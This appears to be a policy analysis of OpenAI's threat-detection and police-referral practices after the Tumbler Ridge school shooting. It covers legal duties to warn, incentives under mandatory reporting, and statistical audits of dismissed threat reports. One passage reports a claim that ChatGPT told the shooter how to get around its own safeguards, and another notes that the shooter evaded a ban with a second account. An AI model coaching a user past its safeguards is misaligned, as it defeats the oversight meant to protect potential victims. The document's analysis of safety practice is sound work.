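On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, as Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for catching banned users who return, but it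 had not caught her.

The lawsuits make a stronger claim. British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting.

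In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, which also noted a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. The conversations, which may soon be available, should help show whether reviewers misapplied a reasonable standard or the standard itself was bad.

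On either reading, detection worked in June 2025. The software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI thought it serious enough to ban. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed what happened next, because OpenAI had already found the case and did not refer it to the police. Detection did fail with the second account, when OpenAI did not recognize the returning user.

### What the old standard required and what replaced it

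O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, the means and the timing with ChatGPT. If each of the three appeared independently in half of the conversations of people who go on to attack, only one conversation in eight would meet a rule that requires them all. In the other seven, the attacker may have worked out the missing details on paper, with a search engine or with another chatbot.

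The requirement that violence be imminent is harder to fix. Nearly eight months passed between the flag and the attack, and in June Van Rootselaar may not have chosen a date or even decided to attack. The revised standard keeps this requirement. OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. OpenAI must therefore now accept weaker evidence that violence is near, but it has not published the detailed criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much weaker.

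In the letter, OpenAI also says it brought in outside experts "several months ago" to help refine the criteria. If the company loosened the criteria before February 10, it had already banned an account that met the new ones, and might have found it by reviewing old bans.

The April post describes the current process in stages:

1. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan conversations and user behavior for signs of harm.
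2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, including any pattern over time. They can dismiss it, act on a violation of the rules or escalate it.
3. Investigators assess a small number of escalated cases using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

A ban and a police referral protect against different things. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT to prepare an attack, but it also means the company can no longer see what that person is doing unless it recognizes a new account. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that the shooter bypassed the ban by opening a second account. A banned user whom the company has not referred may be as dangerous as before and no longer monitored by anyone.

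The same problem could affect a newer safeguard. OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Ending a conversation may keep the chatbot from feeding the fixation, but the user may then never write the message that would have justified a referral. A reviewer should therefore read such conversations soon after they end.

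### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Based on the company's year-old figure of 800 million weekly users, that is about one referral for every 4 million users. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which agencies received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

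The number of accounts people reviewed is also missing. Two hundred referrals could come from 400 reviewed accounts or from 400,000, and the chance that a reviewer dismissed a real threat would differ greatly between the two. The outcomes of the referrals matter just as much. If the police found that only one of the 200 people was planning violence, the other 199 came to their attention needlessly. If 100 were, the standard is probably still too strict, because there are likely to be many real threats just below it. The hardest figure to obtain is the number of users who hurt someone after OpenAI reviewed their accounts and did not refer them. The public knows of one such case because the attack made headlines.

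OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, which Rijo describes. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT over two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days. On August 13 the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

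By those dates, the police arrested him around June 20, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and it can't be one of the 200 or so counted for that quarter. The case still shows that a referral can lead to an arrest in another country.

It also shows how a referral can harm someone whom no court has convicted. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a violent message means something different if the chatbot had just suggested the idea or if the user was writing a story with it. A company that refers a user should send enough of the conversation for the police to see that context.

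OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not committed to publishing any of the missing figures. Its page *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments to OpenAI for the first half of 2026, which are not referrals from OpenAI to the police.

### What other companies say they do

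Other companies' published policies are broader and less detailed. As of 2025, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy let the company disclose personal data if it determined this was necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Google says in its guidance on government requests that it may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta says in its rules on violence and incitement that it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

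These policies allow the companies to go to the police but do not say how likely or how soon the harm has to be. The same conversation could therefore lead to a police visit on one service and to nothing on another. Two weeks after the attack, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that every AI company sets its own policy on when to tell the police.

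### What the law allows and requires

US law permits companies to report threats but generally does not require them to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers of communication and storage services may disclose. An exception lets them give message contents to a government body if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the act long before today's AI chatbots existed, so how far it covers them is debatable.

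The exception suits a threat to attack a school tomorrow better than a disturbing conversation that mentions no date. The act's definition of a government body also covers only US federal, state and local bodies, which may be why OpenAI sent the Brazilian case to the FBI instead of directly to Brazil. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses similarly permits disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. The article may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

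American courts have imposed a related duty on therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university clinic in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognizes, or should recognize, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may require more than telling the police.

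An AI company differs from a therapist in ways that matter for this duty, which the court based on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through software. The company's position is closer to a therapist's once a trained reviewer has read a user's conversations and discussed with colleagues whether to call the police.

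Even a duty modeled on *Tarasoff* might not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge case. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar wrote about gun violence without saying whom she would attack, a therapist told the same things might have had no duty under that rule.

Some evidence also suggests that such duties can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared US states as they adopted different rules for therapists, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they know a therapist has to report them, and therapists may avoid dangerous patients, but state-level data cannot show whether either happened. Other differences between the states may also explain part of the result,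 so this one study is a reason for caution but does not prove that reporting leads to more deaths.

### The lawsuits

The suits over Tumbler Ridge could establish a duty for AI companies before any legislature does. Victims' families filed seven, and in September 2026 their law firm announced 30 more from people including students and teachers at the school. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

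British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. It wants OpenAI to help pay for the province's recovery, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. If it wins that order, a judge would in effect set part of OpenAI's referral policy.

The families are suing OpenAI, arguing that it was negligent because it did not report the shooter's conversations. As Weichel reported, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. A ruling on that argument would decide where the families can sue but leave open whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

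A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no obligation to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to say it had no way of knowing in the Tumbler Ridge case, where its staff had already reviewed the account.

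The families also have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the attack. That depends on what the police would have done in June 2025 with a report about a teenager's conversations, and whether their response would still have made a difference eight months later. This is uncertain, since the police in Southport received three referrals and closed all of them.

### Whether penalties lead to useless reports

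A large damages award or a fine for staying silent would push companies to report more. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts studied the possible side effects for banks, which have to report suspicious transactions and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. In his model, a bank is never certain which transactions are criminal, and it can tell the government that a transaction is suspicious but not exactly how suspicious. If the fine is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, and the government learns as little as if the bank had reported nothing.

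As a simplified example, suppose a company's reviewers sort flagged accounts into four groups of 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 accounts, and each group contains ten real threats. The company pays $100 to file a report and a fine for each real threat it doesn't report. It will report an account if the chance that the account is a real threat, multiplied by the fine, is more than $100. The police can check 1,000 reports and have to pick them at random because all the reports look alike.

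| Fine | Risk above which the company reports | Reports | Real threats reported | Real threats the police check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,200 | 20 | 9 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 22,200 | 30 | 1.4 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 222,200 | 40 | 0.2 |

At the highest fine, the company reports all 40 real threats, but the police will probably check none of them. More than 222,000 harmless users also end up with some kind of police record.

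The result depends on the reports looking alike to the police. If the company said which group each account came from, the police could check the 200 riskiest accounts and 800 of the next 2,000, and would find about 14 real threats under any of the three higher fines. A law that requires reports should therefore also require companies to say how serious they think each case is, and why. But the company has a reason not to be candid, because a low rating will look very bad in court if the person later attacks someone.

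Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000, so a company facing a $100,000 fine would report only the riskiest 200 accounts. But he recognized that banks need a reason to monitor transactions at all. If fines are too low, or apply only to threats that a company already knows about, not looking for threats may be the company's cheapest option.

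### What the CyberTipline shows

The United States has tried mandatory reporting on a large scale for child sexual abuse. When online companies learn of apparent abuse material, they must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The law does not require them to search for it, partly for a constitutional reason. If the government made companies search, courts might treat them as its agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant.

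The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed people at platforms, at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and in law enforcement. They found that police had more reports than they could investigate and often could not tell which would lead them to a child in danger. Two reports could look equally serious when only one involved ongoing abuse. By one estimate in the study, 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest.

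Fear of fines may have been one cause of this, as in the crying wolf problem, but there were others. Many reports were poor because companies left important fields blank or did not give engineers time to improve the reporting software. Users also shared some illegal images as jokes or out of outrage, which produced many reports about people who were not abusing children.

Events in 2024 fit the theory even less well. The REPORT Act, which became law that May, added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to the crimes that companies must report. It also raised the maximum fine for a large company's first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. Yet reports fell to 20.5 million that year. The national center had begun to let companies bundle reports about the same viral material, and wider use of encryption may also have hidden some abuse. How a center counts and groups reports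 can evidently affect its workload more than the size of the fine does.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with about two referrals a day for violence in the third quarter. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or image, so the number of people reported is smaller.

Mandatory reporting of abuse images is only a limited guide to how mandatory reporting of violent threats would work. An abuse image is itself illegal, and software can often recognize it by matching it to a known file. A conversation about violence is usually legal, and a reviewer has to predict what the person will do. Mandatory reports about violence would therefore probably contain a larger share of mistakes.

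### Duty, discretion or crisis services

Most of the debate is about three policies: leaving the decision to the company, requiring it to report, and sending the user to a crisis service instead of the police.

Letting the company decide when to refer a user to the police has advantages. Its reviewers can read the whole conversation, and it can change its criteria within weeks of learning of a mistake, whereas a legislature may take years. But referring users can frighten away customers, and failing to refer one can bring a lawsuit, so the company's threshold may depend on which it fears more at the time. People outside the company usually learn about its decisions only after something has gone wrong.

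A legal duty would hold every company to the same standard and make elected officials responsible for it. Much depends on how the duty is worded. Laidlaw said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", and the numbers support this. OpenAI's current rate of about 800 referrals a year would add only 0.05% to the 1.6 million tips the FBI's center receives. But if the company reported just one in a million of its weekly users each week, it would make about 10,400 referrals a quarter, about 50 times the current rate.

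Nearly all of the additional people would be harmless, such as novelists, people with frightening intrusive thoughts, and teenagers trying to be shocking. The expected-cost rule can justify many unnecessary checks if an attack would be terrible enough, but a check by a company reviewer does much less harm than a visit from armed police. Before sending a doubtful case to the police, a company should first try less harmful ways to learn more, such as reading the user's earlier conversations and looking for other accounts.

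Self-censorship also reduces the benefit of referrals. Suppose half of future attackers reveal enough to ChatGPT for a reviewer to recognize the danger. If news about referrals leads a fifth of them to stop writing about their plans, the share a reviewer could recognize falls from 50% to 40%. Some harmless users will also stop writing about dark thoughts, including some whom talking would have helped. There are no published figures on the size of this effect for chatbots. The loss is likely to be greater if users believe any dark remark could reach the police, which is a reason for companies to say plainly what they refer and how rarely.

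A company can offer crisis services at a much lower level of risk than it would need to call the police, because an unnecessary offer does little harm. OpenAI already treats danger to oneself differently from danger to others. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But crisis services depend on the user accepting the offer. Someone who has decided to kill other people can ignore it, so a crisis line cannot replace the police when the evidence of danger to others is strong.

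Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require a large chatbot service to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. The service would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human being is available. The bill does not require companies to report anyone to the police, but they would have to tell a new regulator which criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police, and how many notifications they made, to which agencies, and in what circumstances.

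Critics fear that this will still expose private conversations. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the federal police could count as a crisis service, so companies might have to send them conversations. The bill's wording does not support that reading, because it directs the user to the service and does not mention handing over the conversation. Indirect pressure is a more plausible concern, since a company that has to publish its criteria and its number of notifications may refer more people to avoid looking careless.

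The maximum fine under the bill is 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The crying wolf model suggests that companies facing such a fine would interrupt conversations at the slightest hint of violence. That would do less damage than needless police reports, but users who see the same crisis message every time they discuss a war film will learn to ignore it.

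A duty to report could still come later. The bill lets the government add measures by regulation for users who express violent intentions, and these might include notifying the police. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 31 of them to a commission that does not yet exist. The government's legal review, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill affects. A rule that made companies search conversations for the police would raise a much more serious concern about unreasonable searches than the current bill does.

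British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A parliamentary committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Two small amendments to the bill would help more than a broad duty to report. Deleting "if any" would make it much harder for a company to comply by stating that it has no criteria for notifying the police. The second amendment would require a company to report not only how many cases it sent to the police, as the bill already does, but also how many its reviewers considered and closed, and what the police found. With that information, the regulator could begin to judge before the next attack whether a company's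 standard is too strict or too loose.

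## How to check the reports that were set aside

The FBI learned that it had wrongly closed the January 2018 call about Nikolas Cruz only after he killed 17 people. To find its misses before an attack, a center has to reread reports it has dismissed. In the running example, the software sets aside about 1,485,000 reports a year, including two or three real threats. The examiners then close about 14,250 of the reports it flags, including about five real threats.

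### The elusion test

One way to check the set-aside reports is to sample them, as lawyers do with documents in a lawsuit. Each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the dispute. A company may hold millions, so its lawyers use search terms or software to pick out the likely ones and leave the rest unread. They then read a random sample of the unread documents and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate. Multiplying that rate by the total number of unread documents gives an estimate of how many relevant ones they missed.

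Courts sometimes order a party to test the documents its search left out. In one patent case, a court-appointed official made the company Deal Genius redo part of its search for relevant emails and then run such a test, according to FindLaw. The law firm Sidley explains that the test covers both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and judged irrelevant. A tip center should likewise check both the reports its software set aside and those its examiners closed.

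Early practitioners often read 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to this number an "odd fixation". In the running example, a margin of two percentage points on 1,485,000 reports is 29,700 reports, about 600 times the number of real threats.

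A terrible screen can also have a low elusion rate. If a center closed all 1,500,000 reports unread, it would miss every threat and still have an elusion rate of 0.003%. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it is.

### What an empty sample proves

Suppose the center reads 3,000 random reports from those the software set aside and finds no real threats. If a share p of the set-aside reports were real threats, the chance of this result would be (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Estimating this p by dividing three by the sample size is called the rule of three.

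After 500 hours of reading, the center could say with 95% confidence only that it had missed fewer than about 1,500 threats (one in 1,000 of the 1,485,000 reports set aside), even though it receives only 50 threats a year. The sample would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of the two or three threats the center really missed.

To rule out k or more misses, the center has to read a share f of the pile, where (1 − f)^k = 5%. The table applies only if the sample contains no real threats and the readers would have recognized any that were there.

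| Number of misses to rule out | Share of the pile to read | Reports | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.3% | 4,400 | 740 |
| 100 or more | 3% | 44,000 | 7,300 |
| 10 or more | 26% | 384,000 | 64,000 |
| 5 or more | 45% | 669,000 | 112,000 |

Ruling out ten or more real threats in the pile would occupy about 38 full-time examiners for a year, and would work only if the quarter of the pile they examined contained none. If the pile contains two or three real threats, the chance of that is only about even.

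Readers make mistakes too. If they recognize only 70% of real threats, the center has to read 37% of the pile instead of 26%. They will also flag some harmless reports. If they wrongly flag 1% of what they read, a sample of 384,000 will give someone about 3,800 harmless reports to investigate. A lawyer can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it, but someone reading a threat report can tell only whether it deserved more attention. The test therefore measures poor decisions to set reports aside more directly than it measures missed attackers.

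Repeating the test until it succeeds makes it unreliable. Suppose the pile contains 1,500 threats, and a sample of 3,000 reports has a 5% chance of including none of them. A center that draws a new sample every month and stops at the first one without a threat has a 46% chance of passing within a year. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this as a known flaw in legal practice, where some lawyers retrain their software after each failed sample and then test again.

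### Looking where misses are likely

A center will find more misses if it reads a larger share of the reports just below the software's threshold. Suppose 75,000 reports lie in that band, including two of the 2.5 misses in an average year. If the center reads 15,000 of them (one in five) and 3,000 of the other 1,410,000 (one in 470), it would find a missed threat about every two and a half years, compared with one every 33 years if it read 18,000 reports at random from the whole pile.

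Because the two groups have different chances of selection, the center has to weight what it finds:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (misses found × reports in the band / reports read in the band)

Each miss found in the upper band counts as five, and each one found in the lower band counts as 470. The estimate is right on average over many years but unreliable in any single year. In about two-thirds of years the center finds no misses, so the estimate is zero. In most other years it finds one miss in the upper band, so the estimate is five, twice the true average. Very rarely, it finds a miss in the lower band, and the estimate is 470 or more. Even when the lower-band sample contains no misses, there could still be about 1,400 in that band. The method is therefore weakest for the threats the software misjudged most badly, such as a veiled threat in unfamiliar slang. It also fails if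 staff pick reports by hand, because nobody can then calculate the weights. The small random sample is still worth keeping, partly because it gives developers labels for reports that weren't chosen for looking suspicious.

The reports that examiners closed are a much better place to look for missed threats than the reports the software set aside. In the running example, about 1 in 3,000 of the examiners' closed reports is a real threat, compared with 1 in 594,000 of the software's. The examiners' reports make up less than 1% of all the set-aside reports but contain about two-thirds of the misses.

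Another option is to run a second model on everything the software set aside and have people read the reports that the second model flags. The table assumes that the second model also has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and that its errors are unrelated to the first model's.

| What people read | Reports | Hours | Real threats among them in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the software's pile | 3,000 | 500 | 0.005 |
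| One in five of those just below the threshold | 15,000 | 2,500 | 0.4 |
| Those set aside by one model and flagged by the other | 14,850 | 2,475 | 2.4 |
| All those the examiners closed | 14,250 | 2,375 | 4.75 |

With one and a half extra full-time examiners, this center should start with the last row. The new examiners should not know the first examiner's decision or reasons. Even so, they will probably recover fewer than 90% of the missed threats, because they will find many of the same reports unconvincing as the first examiner did. If they also forward 5% of the harmless reports, the police will receive about 710 more false alarms a year, nearly doubling the current 750.

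### Estimating the misses that nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then making a second catch. If three-quarters of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about three-quarters of the fish. This is called capture-recapture. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

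N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one screen finds 40 confirmed threats, another finds 36, and 30 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 40 × 36 / 30 = 48. Together the screens found 46 different threats, so both missed about two, with a margin of error of about three.

The formula assumes that the second screen is equally likely to catch a threat whether or not the first caught it. Suppose there are 50 real threats, 40 explicit and 10 veiled, and each screen independently catches 90% of the explicit threats and none of the veiled ones. Each screen then finds 36 threats, about 32.4 are on both lists, and the formula gives an estimated total of 40. The center would conclude that it had found nearly every threat, when it had missed all 10 veiled ones.

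A center also has to run both screens on all the reports. If the second screen covers only the reports the first set aside, no threat can appear on both lists, and the formula divides by zero. A better second list would come from outside the tip line, such as a list of people arrested for planning attacks that the police learned about in some other way. The center could then check how many of these people it had received reports about and how many of those reports it had passed on. But people the police catch may differ from those nobody notices.

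### Sending in test reports

Staff can get around the shortage of real threats by inserting test threats, because the center knows how many it sent. Suppose staff send 300 realistic tips through the phone line, the web form and the other usual channels. In the running example, the software would drop about 15 and the examiners would close about 28. The whole process would therefore catch about 86% of the tests, give or take four percentage points, and the center would know where it lost each of the others. No random sample that the center could realistically review would measure this so precisely.

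The result is reliable only if the tests resemble real reports. If a staff member writes 300 explicit threats with names and dates, the center learns nothing about how well it catches veiled ones. Tests written by a language model may be unusually easy for a similar model to catch. It would be more useful to rewrite real tips that a center once missed, such as the January 2018 call, with the names and places changed. Examiners must also be unable to tell the tests from real reports, or they will perform better on the tests.

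### Matching attacks to closed reports

Breast-screening programs count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. A tip center can do a similar check by searching its closed reports for the attacker after every attack. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2020), by the Justice Department's inspector general, lists six attacks by people the FBI had already assessed or investigated. In five of them, the FBI had no open case on the attacker at the time.

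| Attack | FBI closed its earlier case | Time until the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood, November 2009 | June 2009 | Under 5 months |
| Boston Marathon, April 2013 | June 2011 | 22 months |
| Orlando nightclub, June 2016 | March 2014 | 27 months |
| New York and New Jersey, September 2016 | September 2014 | 24 months |
| Fort Lauderdale airport, January 2017 | November 2016 | 5 weeks |

In the sixth case, a 2015 attack in Garland, Texas, the FBI had reopened its investigation before the attack.

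A center that searched only the previous year's closures would have found two of these five. Matching has to cover several years, so its results always arrive late. It also can't distinguish a bad closure from a sound one where the person changed afterward. Some field offices told the auditors that people can turn to violence after the FBI closes a case. A miss rate can't be calculated from the six attacks, because the count leaves out attackers whom nobody had reported and plots that the FBI stopped.

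### The FBI's review of its closed cases

The Fort Lauderdale attack led to the largest known re-examination of closed threat reports. In February 2017 the FBI's deputy director told every field office to review the terrorism assessments it had closed from 2014 through 2016. The offices filled in a questionnaire about each assessment, with questions such as whether agents had interviewed the subject and searched the right databases. The FBI concluded that 6% of the assessments needed more investigation. That figure measures how often the work was incomplete, so it is only weak evidence of how many of the people were dangerous.

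The true share of deficient assessments may have been higher than the 6% found. The offices, checking their own closures, found 92% of those. Headquarters staff then checked at least a tenth of all assessments, chosen from those the offices had approved, and found the other 8%. If they checked exactly a tenth, about 5% of what they read was deficient. If the approved assessments they didn't read were deficient at the same rate, the total would be about 10%.

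This estimate is rough because the headquarters sample was not random. Managers could choose the cases, and one told the auditors that he had picked "easy" ones, which would make the estimate too low. Another enlarged the sample for one office after finding problems there, which would make it too high.

Field offices were slow to fix the deficient assessments after the review found them. About a year after the review, auditors visited two offices and found that one or both had done nothing about some of the assessments and had started on others only weeks before the visit. The auditors told headquarters in July 2018. Headquarters then found that offices had taken no action on nearly 40% of the deficient assessments, 18 months after the problems came to light. On a second look, about two-thirds of these did need more work. By February 2019 the FBI had finished that work or reopened the assessments.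 Some had become full investigations, but DOJ OIG redacted the number.

Headquarters officials said they had no formal process for making sure the offices acted, and that the offices were responsible. The offices said reviewing old cases while handling new ones was a heavy burden. An earlier FBI study had found that agents had become desensitized because so many reports were hoaxes, malicious accusations or the product of mental illness, which may help explain the incomplete work.

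The FBI's lawyers also advised against running new database searches on people whose assessments had been adequate, because the searches could infringe those people's civil liberties. The Chicago and New York offices ran them anyway, and New York reopened a small percentage of its cases because of what it found. Headquarters ran the same searches for two other offices and had found nothing new after checking 63% of their cases. Repeated searches therefore have some benefit, but they mean investigating many people again without any new complaint against them.

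The Boston case shows why someone other than the original agent should be able to reopen an assessment. The agent who assessed Tamerlan Tsarnaev had set up an alert for foreign travel. When Tsarnaev later went to Russia, the agent may never have received the alert, but he said he would not have acted on it because he had already closed the assessment. His supervisors said the trip warranted further investigation.

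An audit of closed reports needs a named person in charge, a deadline for acting on what it finds, and authority to reopen cases even if the people who closed them object. The audit's figures would be more reliable if someone outside the office chose the reports at random.

FBI headquarters now has to approve the closure of each terrorism assessment within 15 days, and the bureau now tracks how often it reopens assessments. The FBI also accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations in 2019. One was to examine the field offices' own projects for revisiting people from closed cases and decide whether every office should have such a project. DOJ OIG still listed that recommendation as open on August 31, 2025. The Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026) does not include the audit among the items unfinished at the end of 2025.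 The FBI may have settled the question by then, but that list does not include its decision.

Later audits have had a similar problem. GAO reported in January 2026 that the FBI had created a process for following up on the Justice Department's reviews of its field offices but had not decided who would run it permanently. These reviews cover each office about every four years and include some reports that the FBI chose not to assess. But they mainly check whether agents had a proper purpose and used permitted methods, which does more to protect people from unjustified inquiries than to uncover missed threats.

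The FBI also relies on staff to report their own serious breaches of the rules for assessments. Staff reported about 160 in six years, while the bureau was completing roughly 18,000 assessments a year. That is fewer than 2 reported breaches per 1,000 assessments, whereas the 2017 review found 6% deficient. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the review used a different standard. FBI officials told GAO that self-reporting probably produces an undercount.

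### Applying a new standard to old cases

When a center changes its standard, some of its old decisions become wrong under the new one. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, OpenAI said that under its revised criteria it would have referred the shooter's banned account to the police. Other accounts it reviewed under the old criteria might also meet the new ones.

In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company review every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the federal police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). According to Global News, Solomon said Altman had confirmed that OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*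 noted that the company itself had not yet confirmed the commitments. No results of the review appear to be public, including how many cases OpenAI reread or how many it referred.

Global News reported that OpenAI had separately promised to keep analyzing how it judges whether a risk is imminent and credible. A reviewer who rereads a nine-month-old conversation should record whether the danger looked imminent when the user wrote it and whether it looks imminent now. Reviewers need the first answer to count the cases the old standard missed and the second to decide whether to call the police. The second answer will often be unclear until someone checks what the user has done since.

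Rereading flagged cases takes fairly little work. If reviewers had closed 50,000 cases in a year (an invented number), rereading them at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for about five full-time reviewers. If 1% met the new standard, the company would have 500 referrals to make at once, more than twice its total for the third quarter of 2026. It would have to tell the police which were most urgent.

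Such a review can't find users whom the software never flagged. If OpenAI lowers its detection threshold, it has to rescan old conversations to find what it missed under the previous threshold, and it can rescan only those it has kept. It would also search the private conversations of many people who had given no reason for concern.

### Having language models reread everything

Software can now reread all the reports that were set aside at little cost. If a language model cost a tenth of a cent per report, the center in the running example could reread all 1,485,000 for about $1,500, while people would need nearly 250,000 hours. Most of the expense would come afterward, from the roughly 2,500 hours examiners would spend on the 14,850 or so reports that the model wrongly flagged.

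The difficulty is that the second model may overlook the same threats as the first. Suppose each model misses a share q of real threats, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Then

share of the first model's misses that the second catches = (1 − q) × (1 − r)

The table applies this to the 2.5 threats that the first model misses in an average year, with q at 5%.

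| Correlation between misses | Share the second model catches | Threats recovered a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.2 |
| 0.77 | 22% | 0.5 |

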